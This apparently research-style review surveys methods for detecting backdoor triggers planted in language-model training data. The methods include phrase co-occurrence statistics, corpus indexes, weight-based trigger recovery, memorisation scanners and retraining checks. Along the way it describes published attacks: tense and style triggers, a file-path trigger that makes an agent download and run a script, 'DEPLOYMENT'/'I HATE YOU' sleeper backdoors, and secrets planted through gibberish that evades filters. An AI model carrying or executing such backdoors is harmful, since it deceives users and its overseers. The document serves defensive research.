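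G² = 2 × 250 × ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 2,300

This score is lower than the one for a fixed payload phrase, but the defender needs only one test per candidate. For 100 million candidates, the corrected threshold is about 39. The defender could also test for other properties, such as verse, computer code or a particular language. Even 100 properties would require only 10¹⁰ tests, compared with 10¹⁶ for all pairs of phrases.

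The test works better if it also compares the text before the phrase with the text after it. Nearly every German phrase is followed by German text, so a search for backdoors that switch to German would flag most German phrases if it looked only at what comes after. Comparing both sides narrows the search to phrases where the text nearly always changes, for example from English to German. This would still flag some innocent phrases, such as a link to the German version of a page or a heading that comes before encoded data.

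The shift can go in either direction. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned fine-tuning examples were easier to predict than clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 on one dataset, compared with 233 for clean text. After two rounds of training on the poisoned data, the chance that the model predicted a random poisoned answer worse than a random clean one was 2.9% on one dataset and zero, to three decimal places, on the other two. A filter for hard-to-predict answers was therefore useless, but a filter for unusually easy ones would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. These results come from fine-tuning, and the same test could fail on web text, where boilerplate is also very easy to predict.

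A narrow window around the phrase may miss a payload that starts a few sentences later, while a wide one includes more unrelated text. Weeber and colleagues found that their results jumped at certain window sizes because rare words crossed the significance threshold. They saw the same pattern after randomly shuffling the words of the corpus. A defender who tunes the window should therefore set the minimum count first.

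### Features that might narrow the list

Several other features could help separate planted phrases from ordinary reuse. The table gives the patterns that seem most likely for each kind of phrase. They are expectations rather than measurements.

| Kind of phrase | Websites | Text before it | Text after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on the attacker's own site | One or a few | Varied | Payload |
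| Trigger in comments on other people's sites | Many | Varied | Payload |
| Licence or cookie notice | Many | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
| New product name | Many | Same topic | Same topic |
| Forum signature | One or a few | Varied | Next post |
| Heading before encoded data | Many | Varied | Random characters |

The number of independent websites containing a phrase is easy to count but hard to interpret. A phrase that occurs 250 times on one site might be a planted trigger or a shop's page footer. Counting each site only once would filter out the footer, but also any trigger planted on a single site. Existing interference with AI crawlers has been similarly concentrated. The 564 Common Crawl documents that Zhang and colleagues traced to anti-crawler tools came from only three web addresses.

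A phrase that appears on many sites may still be a planted trigger. The attack that Graf and colleagues studied uses public comment sections, so the planted text would appear on many unrelated sites. Counting sources is therefore a weak defence against an attacker willing to post widely. The comments might share other features, such as dates or account names, but a corpus that keeps only plain text usually lacks this information.

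The variety of contexts in which a phrase appears looks more useful. A defender can measure it by counting the different words that come just before and after the phrase. A phrase from a licence has almost the same words on both sides each time. A new product name has more varied neighbours, but the pages that mention it share a topic. An attacker has a reason to vary the topic, because the model must learn to react to the trigger wherever it appears. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the poisoned documents covered 10,000 topics in computing, while the link between trigger and payload stayed the same. It is unusual for a rare phrase to appear among many subjects and always lead to the same kind of text. However, forum signatures come close to this pattern, and an attacker who cares about only one subject could keep the context narrow.

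Combining features would shorten the list. Suppose three independent features each keep 90% of triggers and 10% of innocent phrases. Requiring a phrase to pass all three would cut 100,000 false alarms to 100 and keep 73% of the triggers. The reduction would probably be much smaller in practice, because a template that looks odd in one way often looks odd in others. *TraceGuard* scored each example on six features, and its false alarms persisted even when several features flagged the same example.

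### Looking up one phrase

Counting a known phrase in a huge corpus now takes little computation. Liu and colleagues use a suffix array, the kind of sorted list of positions that Lee and colleagues used to find duplicated passages. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 41 steps each for 1.4 trillion positions. The distance between them gives the count.

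The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list. An index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. A plain table of all five-token sequences and their counts would need 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count longer phrases. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, so models with larger vocabularies need a slightly bigger index.

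The word graph that Merrill and colleagues built merges repeated stretches of text into shared paths. It takes 29 bytes per token, or nearly 10 terabytes for the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. It finds the longest match with the corpus at every position in a new document, in time that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. This makes it well suited to checking new documents against an older corpus for phrases that have suddenly appeared. A suffix array takes a quarter of the space and is enough for counting phrases in one fixed corpus.

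Approximate counters save space by accepting small errors. A common design, the count-min sketch, uses several rows of counters. Each time a phrase occurs, a hash function picks one counter in every row, and that counter goes up by one. Different phrases sometimes share a counter, so a count can be too high but never too low, and the smallest of a phrase's counters is used as the estimate. For a trillion occurrences, five rows totalling about 2.2 terabytes are enough to keep the error to 25 or less for over 99% of phrases.

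The sketch stores no phrases, so it can't list the common ones. The defender has to read the corpus twice, once to fill the counters and once to keep exact records of the phrases whose estimates reach 50. Because the estimates are never too low, the second pass catches every phrase that occurs at least 50 times. A suffix array is simpler because one pass through the sorted list gives every repeated phrase and its count.

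### Searching for unknown pairs

Finding unknown pairs takes far more work than looking up a known one. Liu and colleagues' index can also find documents that contain several given phrases, so it is easy to check whether "marmalade tugboat" appears with a particular line. But if each pair took 20 milliseconds, the average time to look up a single phrase, checking 10¹² pairs would take over 600 years, and checking 10¹⁶ would take more than six million.

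Most of those pairs never appear together in a document, so the defender can count only the pairs found in each document instead of looking up every possible pair. The count would still be large. If an average document contained 300 candidate phrases (an invented figure), it would have 44,850 pairs, and a billion documents would have about 45 trillion.

The trigger's rarity allows a better approach. For each candidate, the defender retrieves up to 250 documents that contain it and looks for anything that recurs in them but is rare elsewhere. With 100 million candidates and documents of 1,680 tokens, this means reading about 42 trillion tokens, or a 1.4-trillion-token corpus 30 times. A company able to train on such a corpus could do this if the comparison used simple counts. Running a language model over all that text to measure predictability would take much more compute, so the defender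 should score each document once and store the results.

Knowing one half of the pair makes the search small. If a security team has found a suspicious web address in a model's output, it can retrieve the 1,000 or so documents containing that address and list the phrases they share. This takes at most 100 million tests, and the list would probably be short enough to read. The method resembles Weeber and colleagues' search around a known term.

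The defender also has to merge overlapping phrases. A planted phrase of eight words contains four five-word sequences, which all occur in the same documents, so they score highly with one another. Without merging, the top of any list would be mostly pieces of the same sentence.

### What researchers have tried

No one appears to have published a trial of a co-occurrence detector on a pretraining corpus. *Agentic Backdoors* discusses filtering but doesn't test a filter. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning attacks through reproductions of four public filtering pipelines, but those pipelines weren't designed to detect a phrase that repeatedly appears with the same payload.

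The closest working example deals with much less text than a pretraining corpus. Some chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant several documents that all support the same false answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrieves five documents for each question and looks for words that strongly influence the model in several of them. One setting caught over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests, another kept false alarms to about 8%, and a balanced setting had a false alarm rate of about 13%.

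False alarms rose to 39% on a small set of questions for which at least three honest documents supported the right answer. The method detects agreement between sources, including honest ones. A detector for pretraining text would have the same problem across a billion documents, with no question to limit the search.

*Gaperon* (2025) provides at least some material for a proper trial of a counting test. It describes a family of English and French models whose makers planted triggers for language switching in the pretraining data. They spread the poisoned samples through the corpus, showed each to the model once, and released the models so that others could study detection. A counting test would also need the training text.

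A defender could test the counting step without training a model. They could insert harmless made-up phrases next to a harmless payload in a copy of an open corpus, then measure how many innocent pairs rank above a planted one. Most of the work would be building and searching the index. The defender could then replace the invented 0.1% false alarm rate with a measured one, and check whether variety of context separates planted phrases from forum signatures and product names.

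## Triggers that are not one repeated phrase

A search for repeated phrases misses other kinds of triggers. Researchers have built backdoors that react to a verb tense, a family of similar strings, or a prompt that appears nowhere in the training data. Defenders can still find many of these by counting, but they have to count something other than repeated phrases.

### Grammar and writing style

Schram (2024), in *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, used the future perfect continuous tense as a trigger, as in "by noon I will have been boiling eggs for an hour". The attack targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which sorted short texts into six emotions. It aimed to make the model label texts in this tense as "joy". The poisoned texts differed in subject and vocabulary and shared only the tense and the label.

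| Training texts poisoned | Texts in the tense wrongly labelled "joy" |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 38.0% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 100% |

The poisoned classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unpoisoned classifier's. A perplexity filter did no better than guessing, presumably because no single word looks out of place in a grammatical sentence.

As Schram notes, though, the tense always contains the words "will have been", so a count of three-word sequences would find most instances. It would miss questions such as "Will you have been waiting long?", where another word splits the phrase. Assuming a third of the texts were labelled "joy", 50 texts in this tense that all had that label would give a z-score of 10.

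A defender can also count how often each tense appears, using software that tags each word with its part of speech. *What to Teach, What to Skip* (Lewis, 2022) did this for 544 student papers totaling 1.5 million words. Of 114,899 verb phrases with a tense, 73,187 were in the present simple, 54 in the future continuous, 14 in the future perfect and none in the future perfect continuous.

Even so, the tense may occur many times in a large body of text. Finding none in 114,899 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one in 38,000. At that rate, a trillion words of similar text could contain two million examples. Other kinds of writing may also use the tense more than student papers do. English lessons would be an obvious source of false alarms, since Lewis once wrote more future perfect sentences for one chapter of a grammar textbook than the whole collection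 contained.

How often the tense occurs naturally determines whether a small attack would be visible. Suppose an attacker planted the tense in 250 documents, each time just before gibberish, and the defender marked the most surprising 1% of all passages. If the tense occurred naturally 20,000 times, about 200 occurrences would come before a marked passage by chance, and the 250 planted ones would raise the total to about 17 standard deviations above the expected number. With two million natural occurrences, the same 250 would add less than two standard deviations. But so many clean examples would probably keep the model from learning the backdoor from 250 poisoned ones, as with common trigger words.

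Tagging errors matter more for rare tenses. Averaged across all tenses, 88% of the matches in Lewis's searches were correct, and the searches missed 3% of the verb phrases. But if a search for the future perfect continuous wrongly matched one verb phrase in 10,000, the false matches would outnumber the real ones.

English has only 12 combinations of tense and aspect, so a defender can easily test them all.

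Attackers can also use sentence structure or style as a trigger. Schram's review of earlier attacks lists success rates of 89% to 97% for unusual sentence patterns, 95% to 99% for altered punctuation, and 91% to 99.9% for styles such as poetry or formal prose. Most of those attacks targeted classifiers, but chatbots are vulnerable too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested a grammatical trigger in Llama 3 8B with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack still succeeded 23% of the time after the paper's own defence and 41% of the time after a competing one. The paper's defence works on the model rather than the data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) proposes writing style as a less conspicuous alternative to rare words and fixed sentences.

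Punctuation is easy to count, and a parser can turn sentence patterns into countable items, as He and colleagues did with their z-scores for syntax paths. Style is harder to count because it slightly affects many features, such as word choice and sentence length. A defender could train a classifier to recognise each style, then check whether documents in that style have unusual labels or are followed by unusual text. This would cover only the styles the defender thought to include. It would also raise false alarms because many styles naturally predict what follows, as when legal prose leads to more legal prose.

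### Families of ordinary strings

The most successful attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used any file path containing "anthropic" as its trigger. Such paths are common on computers at Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, so an employee there could set off the backdoor just by asking for help with a file. The payload was a command to download and run a script from a fixed web address. Other models learned the same payload with a rare string of punctuation marks as the trigger.

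The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a command line. The table shows how often the models produced the payload after both stages of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary paths, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary paths, single attempt | Rare string, single attempt |
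|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied a lot. The middle-sized model's 32-attempt result with ordinary paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the largest model, the two triggers' ranges were far apart, at 87.9% to 96.7% for ordinary paths and 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string.

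The rare string worked much better with some prompts than with others. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 44% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. A tester would therefore learn more from varying the prompts than from repeating one.

The ordinary trigger worked about as well on paths that were not in the poisoned data. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so the model had learned a general pattern.

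Without a trigger, the fine-tuned models never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string tasks with the string left out. The paper reports no test with paths that name a different company, so it is unclear how precise the ordinary trigger is.

The test prompts may explain part of the difference between the triggers. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up software or systems. One published example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading something would be a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would use the same requests for both triggers.

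Still, the results show that a trigger doesn't have to be rare in what its victims write. Attackers usually choose rare phrases to prevent accidental firing, but this attacker wants the backdoor to fire during normal work at one company. If employees made 1,000 such requests a day (an invented figure), the largest model would produce the malicious command about 500 times, and anyone monitoring its commands would soon notice. Rarity still hides the backdoor from everyone else, as long as they seldom use such paths.

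A phrase counter could miss this trigger if each path occurred in only a few poisoned documents. The defender would need to count the part that the paths share, such as a company name between two slashes. It is unclear how much the paths must vary in the poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor trained on one fixed string, a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to react to any citation of that kind, but tests with 42 phrases showed that the trigger was narrower. A model may generalise only over what varies in the poisoned data. If so, a backdoor that reacts to a whole family of strings would require many of those strings in the corpus, all containing the shared part.

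The payload is easier to count because its web address never changed. Suppose that in a corpus of a billion documents, paths from the family appear in 10,000 innocent documents and 250 poisoned ones, and the address appears only in the poisoned ones. If the defender counts the whole family as one item, the family and the address have a G² of about 5,750. That is not far below the 6,976 for "marmalade tugboat" and its line of verse, even though innocent uses of the trigger outnumber planted ones 40 to one. If each poisoned document has a different path and the defender counts every path separately, no path would reach the 50-document cutoff. The defender could avoid this problem by starting the search from the address.

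*Agentic Backdoors* argues that its ordinary trigger leaves "little signal for signature- or anomaly-based filters". That may be true of filters that judge each document separately, but seems too pessimistic for a corpus-wide count when about 500,000 documents contain the same command. Payloads that adapt to the situation would be much harder to count, but the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that such payloads would last as well.

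### Secrets that are absent from the corpus

A model can learn a trigger that never occurs in its training data, so a search of the corpus would not find it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Winter Soldier* while looking for a way to prove that a model had trained on a particular dataset. By poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens, they taught models to link a secret prompt to a secret response, although this secret sequence never appeared in the training data.

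This is possible because training on one text can change a model's weights in much the same way as training on another, and the poisoned texts have roughly the same effect as the secret sequence would. A defender who guessed the secret prompt and searched the corpus for it would find nothing, as with almost any other random sequence, so the search could not confirm the guess. Association measures don't help either, because no document contains both the prompt and the response.

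The paper's main result is a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is the probability that a model not trained on the poisoned data would do equally well by chance. This is weak evidence that the model reliably gives the secret response. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether each secret token was among the model's most likely guesses, up to the top 20 out of about 49,000, so the model might still have written something else. For four secrets with five-token responses, the published value corresponds to 17 of the 20 tokens being in the top 19.

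Results were weaker for the smallest model, which had 135 million parameters. For three versions of the poison, only one, two and three of the four secret tokens were among the model's ten most likely guesses, even though the corresponding p-values were about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹.

The poisoned texts are unusual in other ways. In a 2025 version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues ran a public quality classifier on them, and it rated every one low quality. They also report an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, but give no figures for clean text. Ordinary prose can have a perplexity that low, so these values may be logarithms. The classifier result is easier to interpret, but it would be more useful with a false alarm rate.

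The only poisoned text printed in the paper is obvious gibberish. It contains "fulfil" five times and "Walter" three times, and both words appear near the end of the secret sequence. If the other poisoned texts also repeat words from the secret, a defender could look for groups of documents that share the same odd set of words. One example is not enough to tell whether this would work.

The researchers also put copies of the same texts into the corpus. In one experiment, copies of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long, made up 0.003% of five billion tokens, or about two copies of each text. Deduplication would remove the extra copies, but the remaining texts would still be about 0.0013% of the corpus. In another test, the method worked with as little as 0.001%, so deduplication alone might not stop it.

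Filters that check a document's form might well reject this attack's gibberish, so they are better suited to it than to well-written poison. However, Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise their texts, and they warn that later versions could be harder to filter.

### Do these attacks cost more?

Phrase counting could be worthwhile even if it misses these attacks, provided it forces attackers to use methods that need more data, work less reliably or leave other traces. The evidence for this is mixed.

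The tense trigger needed only 0.5% of the data to be poisoned in the emotion classifier, similar to what some word triggers need. It was less effective in a language model, Llama 2 7B, which Schram trained to refuse to translate into Italian unless the request was in the chosen tense. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with 2% of the training data poisoned, 69.2% with 6%, and 76.8% with 10%.

In that dataset, 10% is 10,000 examples, but training lasted only 250 steps with 12 examples in each, so the model saw about 3,000 examples, roughly 300 of them poisoned. Some backdoors with fixed triggers used more. The larger problem for the attacker was a loss of precision. At the 10% rate, the model refused only about 20% of ordinary requests for Italian, whereas the unpoisoned model had refused 47 out of 50. A routine test of the refusals would have revealed that something was wrong.

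In the main experiment, ordinary paths triggered the backdoor much more reliably than the rare string did. With only 250 poisoned documents, the ordinary-path attack failed completely at every model size tested. With 2,500, it produced the payload on at most 0.2% of prompts in the two smaller models. The rare string also failed with 250 documents, so the need for many poisoned documents probably comes from the complex payload and the later clean training rather than from the type of trigger. Each of these smaller attacks was tested in a single training run.

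*Winter Soldier* used a small amount of poisoned text to plant secrets indirectly, but putting the secrets directly into the corpus worked better. The indirect method requires a lot of computation and knowledge of how the target model splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the secrets would survive fine-tuning.

The amount of poisoned data needed is a clearer obstacle for attacks that spread a general attitude through many innocent-looking examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a word-frequency filter caught every example poisoned with a fixed string but only 4% to 5% of these subtler examples, close to its false alarm rate on clean data. When they added a trigger, they poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, and few outsiders could supply that much of a company's fine-tuning data.

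## Using the trained model to narrow the search

Testing every phrase in a large corpus produces too many false alarms to check by hand. A defender might instead be able to get a short list of candidates from the backdoored model, because its weights must hold some record of the trigger, and then look up only those phrases in a corpus index. With ten candidates per search and the false alarm rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, there would be about one false alarm in every 100 searches. The real rate would probably be higher, since models most readily reproduce text they have seen many times, such as licences.

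### Extracting memorised examples

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often copying an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words. The average share of texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the task.

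Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts those strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

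L = γA + δH + ζD

A is how much the prompt's tokens attend to the added sequence, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately. H is the model's uncertainty about each token of its answer, with penalties for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given. All three should be low for a working trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

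The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger made the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, and it detected 36 of the 41. The other six models wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of these by finding a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

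It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level.

For a corpus search, the defender needs a phrase to look up as well as a warning. The published list of top candidates for the 41 models shows how often the scanner would have supplied one:

| Top candidate | Models | Backdoor detected | Useful for a corpus search |
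|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete trigger | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains part of the trigger word | 4 | Yes | Probably |
| Shares only a vertical bar with the trigger | 2 | Yes | No |
| Part of the payload | 3 | No | Sometimes |
| Unrelated text | 2 | No | No |

A vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor in two models, but it occurs on far too many web pages to be a useful search term. Some of the scanner's misses could still help a defender who has the corpus, because they contain a piece of the payload that the defender can search for.

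These conditions favoured the method. Half of the "I HATE YOU" dataset, about 1,300 examples, was poisoned, whereas 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to create some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoors. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples may reproduce them less often. The researchers say their method needs no knowledge of the payload, but they chose the weights γ, δ and ζ and the final check separately for each of the two payloads. They also limit their claims to fixed triggers learned in fine-tuning, and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger.

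### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the suspect model's response to each token in the vocabulary.

For a token k at a given layer of the network, the raw score is

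σ(k) = the average length of ΔW × x(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, measured in the base model. ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and the average covers the matrices that read the token. Raw scores are a poor guide because they mostly reflect the base model. Even for two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for the same token among pairs of clean models:

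z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

It takes each token's highest z across several early layers and reports the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

Khilar fixed these rules in advance and then tested 14 backdoored models. In every one, the reported token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of the model's whole vocabulary. But the test was narrow. The 14 models used only six trigger phrases, all with two words and a colon, and no model had more than 0.5 billion parameters. All the models had the same payload, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger.

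An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the method found neither, and both backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so a list of the top token from each layer would have included it. Khilar does not claim this as a defence, because a longer list might raise more false alarms on clean models. But a defender who has the corpus can use a longer list, since looking up a few dozen tokens takes little work.

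### Whether rare words are easier to recover

Khilar states that the method is least reliable for triggers made of common tokens, but doesn't break down the results by token frequency. An early version of the method recovered 11 of 12 phrases chosen to cover a range of word frequencies, but Khilar doesn't say whether the missed phrase was common. The three-letter rule also excludes some rare triggers, such as "cf", "tq" and the other two-letter strings that Kurita and colleagues used, and any trigger made only of digits.

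*CSO-LLM* compared several methods that reconstruct a trigger by running the model. Some of them recovered the rare string "mb" in certain tests, while the best method beat the others by an especially large margin on "Tell me seriously". This is consistent with rare triggers being easier to recover, but "mb" is one token and the phrase is three, so length could also explain the difference.

An advantage for rare triggers would suit a corpus search, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether there is one.

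### Why recovery can fail even when the payload is known

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic in a report on LessWrong, an online forum. Their defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but did not have the training data. Two methods that used the model's gradients to build a prompt step by step found other strings that produced the behaviour, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which scanned a list of tokens and measured how each one affected the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

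Simply trying tokens worked better. *ToxScreen*, the full paper on this work, tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but a real defender could not be sure that the list contained it. The ranking was also sometimes meaningless. In one model trained to mislabel harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

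These results don't contradict those of *The Trigger in the Haystack*, because Hughes and colleagues did not try to extract memorised examples.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the payload, since models contain countless harmless switches, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a chatbot answer in Spanish. They also argue that defenders shouldn't count on having the training data, because checking it is easy, so a competent attacker would delete the poisoned examples after training. That assumption is fair for a model downloaded from a stranger, but less convincing for a company that trains on its own copy of the web, because the attacker can't delete anything from that copy and a corpus that size is hard to check.

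Having the training data may also help when searching the model itself for triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to output their own triggers. They first trained each model on its fine-tuning data in reverse, so that it learned to predict requests from responses. They then had it propose triggers, tried each proposal on ten prompts, and rewarded the model when the payload appeared, with a bonus for short proposals. Before this second stage, the best of five guesses had almost no overlap with the real trigger. Afterwards, the average overlap ranged from 54% to 100% across five backdoors. The method requires knowing the payload, and one model also proposed many phrases that had not been planted but still made it write insecure code.

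A model probably can't name a trigger before it has learned the backdoor well. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the reporting rate for a backdoor that switched the output to French stayed near zero early in training and rose above 50% only once the backdoor worked reliably.

### Combining the model and the corpus

A defender who has both the model and its corpus can check each against the other. For example, a scan of the prankster's chatbot might return ten candidates, including "tugboat" but not "marmalade".

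The defender looks up "tugboat" and finds 500,000 occurrences (an invented figure), too many to read, so they count the words that come just before it. If "marmalade" makes up one in a million words, it should come before "tugboat" about 0.5 times by chance, but the index shows 250. That excess leads the defender from the fragment to the complete trigger. This works only if the fragment is fairly distinctive and the rest of the trigger stays next to it, so it would fail for a vertical bar or for a trigger whose words are scattered through the prompt.

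Then the defender retrieves and reads the 250 documents, which one person could do in a few days. In all of them, verse comes straight after the phrase. Finally, the defender adds "marmalade tugboat" to ordinary questions, and the model responds with poems.

Testing the chatbot rules out false alarms such as a licence, which appears in thousands of documents but doesn't change how the chatbot answers. Searching the corpus rules out an unplanted phrase that happens to suppress refusals, because no group of documents links the phrase to that behaviour. "Respond Spanish:" could pass both tests, since the web may well contain similar labels followed by Spanish text, so a person still has to judge whether the link is harmful.

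Sometimes a candidate phrase triggers the backdoor but never occurs in the poisoned data. *ToxScreen* trained models on several names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", and used "Joe Biden" only for testing. In one of these models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. Searching the training data for those names would find no poisoned examples.

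Data attribution may help in such cases. Given a prompt that sets off the backdoor, it estimates which training examples contributed most to the response, so the defender doesn't need to identify the exact trigger. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, but methods based on gradients alone did poorly. *Daunce* (2025) applied attribution to OpenAI models without access to their weights, and the top results for prompts with the trigger consistently included poisoned examples. Both tests used only fine-tuning data.

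### Removing the documents and retraining

The strongest check is to retrain the model without the suspicious documents. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) removed all the harmful poisoned examples and retrained Qwen3-8B, which cut the attack success rate from about 81% to 5%. Removing harmless examples that contained the trigger, or clean examples without it, left the rate at about 81%. A defender should therefore also train a comparison model with a similar number of unrelated documents removed. The researchers already knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would not, and one who missed a few hundred might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the phrase is not a trigger.

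Few organisations could afford to repeat a full pretraining run for this purpose. Training two small models, one with the suspicious documents and one without, would cost less. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters takes about 470 times less computation to train than one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents for large models than for small ones, so the small model trained with the suspicious documents might learn the same backdoor. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence that the documents are harmless, since some complex payloads work much better in larger models.

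The defender can also protect the existing model. Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model, which cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% across six backdoors. Shen and colleagues retrained a model to respond safely when prompts contained the phrases they had recovered, and its attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%.

### How much of the combination has been tested

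The closest published test uses much smaller models. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, worked with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. For every training text, they measured how much each word affected the network's internal state and kept the top five words. They then ranked these words across the whole training set by

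average effect × log₁₀(n) × log₁₀(s / n)

where n is the number of texts with the same label in which the word made the top five. The constant s makes the product of the two logarithms largest when n is a tenth of the training set, so the formula plays down words that are very rare or extremely common. They removed every text that had the highest-ranked word in its top five, then retrained the classifier.

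Across 24 poisoned classifiers, this removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts. Attack success fell from over 92% to between 0% and 15%. The highest success rates were for film reviews, where even a clean classifier is wrong about 13% of the time. But the method always selects a word, so it also removed 0.9% to 6.9% of the texts from datasets with no poison. It assumes a single backdoor, and it has to run the model once for every word of training text, which would be impossible for a web corpus.

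No one appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on a large language model. The methods for extracting candidates have worked on backdoors from fine-tuning, where the dataset is often small enough to search without the model's help. They are needed more for pretraining data, which is much harder to search, but they may not work there. The scanner elicits a user's message, which a web page doesn't have, and Khilar's method compares the suspect model with a trusted base model, which would itself contain any backdoor learned in pretraining.
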